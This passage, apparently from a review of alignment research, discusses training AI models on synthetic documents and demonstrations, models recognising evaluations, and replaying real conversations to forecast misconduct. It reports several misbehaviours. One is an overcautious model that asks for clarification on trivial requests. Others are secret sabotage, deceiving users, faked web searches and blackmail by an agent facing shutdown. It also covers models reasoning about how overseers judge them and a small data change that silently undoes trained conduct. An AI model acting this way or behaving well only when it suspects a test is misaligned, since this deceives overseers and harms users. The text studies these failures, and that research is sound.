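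They also built a test in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships under an invented charter, so no model could already know the rules. The models read about all seven clauses of the charter, but the demonstrations used only five. On the other two, a large model, GLM-4.5-Air, followed the charter 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a copy that had read unrelated documents. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gain shrank further when the documents described those two clauses without worked examples.

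In another version, the demonstrations fitted both the charter and a rule of choosing the cheapest crew. A model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time when the two conflicted. Replacing 164 of the 8,192 demonstrations with ones that favoured the cheapest crew cut this to 13%. In conversation, the model still explained and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only interviewed it would have missed the change.

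OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a more negative result. OpenAI trained a model similar to o4-mini on 340 million tokens of fictional documents about AIs that choose well. The model got better at multiple-choice questions that closely resembled the documents, but on average it did no better as an agent than a model trained without them. On some tests, it behaved worse than a model trained on stories of AIs that choose badly. OpenAI followed the documents with practice in mathematics and coding but no safety training, whereas Li and colleagues followed theirs with demonstrations of good conduct. This could explain part of the disagreement, since documents may have little effect on behaviour without demonstrations.

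The advice recipe has also worked at a second company, Google DeepMind. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes training Gemini 3 Flash on similar conversations. The model improved on all four tests of conduct, which included long conversations and tool use, though the training had neither. Adding documents to the training helped on most of the four tests, but only after weeks of failed attempts, some of which badly damaged the model's other abilities. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that practice on realistic scenarios at OpenAI improved conduct outside the fields it covered. In both of these studies, developers were also evaluating their own models.

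One of Google DeepMind's early failures closely resembles the refund agent that asks everybody. The team wanted the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, and wrote examples of it doing so. Each example was reasonable, but the set contained too few clear requests, and the model began asking for clarification even when a user typed "What is 1+1?" The team now mixes in ordinary conversations and has a language model look for patterns across the whole dataset, because reading one example at a time doesn't reveal them.

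### When a model can recognise a test

A model that can distinguish constructed scenarios from real use may learn good conduct only for the constructed ones. When Wei and colleagues' robot policies recognised the real world, they could use what they had learned from real demonstrations, but a model trained on invented misconduct scenarios has no real examples of the failure. Claude Sonnet 4 finished its general training before Anthropic published the blackmail test, so that training couldn't have included the published scenario, but the model might still have recognised it as some kind of test.

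OpenAI's *production evaluations* reduce this problem by starting from real conversations. In the one OpenAI describes, researchers searched de-identified ChatGPT traffic for conversations that reliably led models to deceive the user. The model under test then writes a new final reply. Because the researchers chose these conversations for their difficulty, the results don't show how often deception would occur in ordinary use.

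A later method corrects this by choosing conversations at random. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take a recent conversation, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. A grader then checks that reply for misconduct. Each variant adds only one invented step to a real conversation, like the shortest of Janner and colleagues' branches.

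Williams and colleagues tested whether a model could recognise such replays by comparing GPT-5.2's behaviour in real traffic, replayed traffic and conventional tests. They used three measures. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each conversation and classified it as a test or not. One monitor flagged private reasoning that mentioned someone testing the model's conduct, and another flagged reasoning about how the model's overseers would judge it.

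| Measure | Real traffic | Replayed traffic | Tests for scheming | Tests for cheating on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions a test of conduct | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Reasoning about how overseers will judge | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

The detector also recognized at least 98.9% of the runs in four sets of mathematics, coding and research problems as tests. It often relied on obvious clues such as exam-style wording. Its false alarms in real traffic were mostly conversations in which people were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. A model that behaved well only when this detector suspected a test would pass nearly every conventional test but behave well in only about one real conversation in twenty.

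The first row shows what a model can work out when asked, not whether it would notice unprompted or act on it. The other two rows are closer to spontaneous suspicion, and they differ far more between the two kinds of conduct test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that awareness of being in a test has already influenced results. But suspicion doesn't always lead to better behaviour. In Lynch and colleagues' laboratory scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro said in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. These numbers are too small to show whether suspicion made sabotage more or less likely.

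Training on constructed material might also reduce misconduct in tests by making models better at recognising tests, a possibility OpenAI raises for documents about AI conduct. If so, the improvement would disappear in real use. Checking this would require comparing trained and untrained models on real or replayed conversations as well as constructed ones.

### What replayed conversations can and can't reveal

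Replays predict real behaviour fairly well. Williams and colleagues looked at cases across several releases where the rate of producing forbidden content had changed by at least half. Replays predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. The researchers also forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 different ways, and fixed the forecasts before looking at the results used to check them. But these forecasts were no better on average than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. The worst error was for using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, which they predicted would happen 1.7 times per 100,000 replies but actually happened 35.2 times.

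The recognition figures come from favourable conditions, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations, whereas a new model would have to continue another model's. Work with tools is even harder to replay, because each action may depend on files or websites that have since changed. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had a language model simulate the tools' replies. When another model had to pick the real run from a pair, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator could consult the original run, the code as it stood at the time, past tool replies and read-only network services.

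Developers also have few or no real examples of very rare failures to replay. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a random sample of a million will contain no examples about 90% of the time. Blackmail by an agent facing shutdown may be that rare, so studying it or training against it still requires constructing the scenario.
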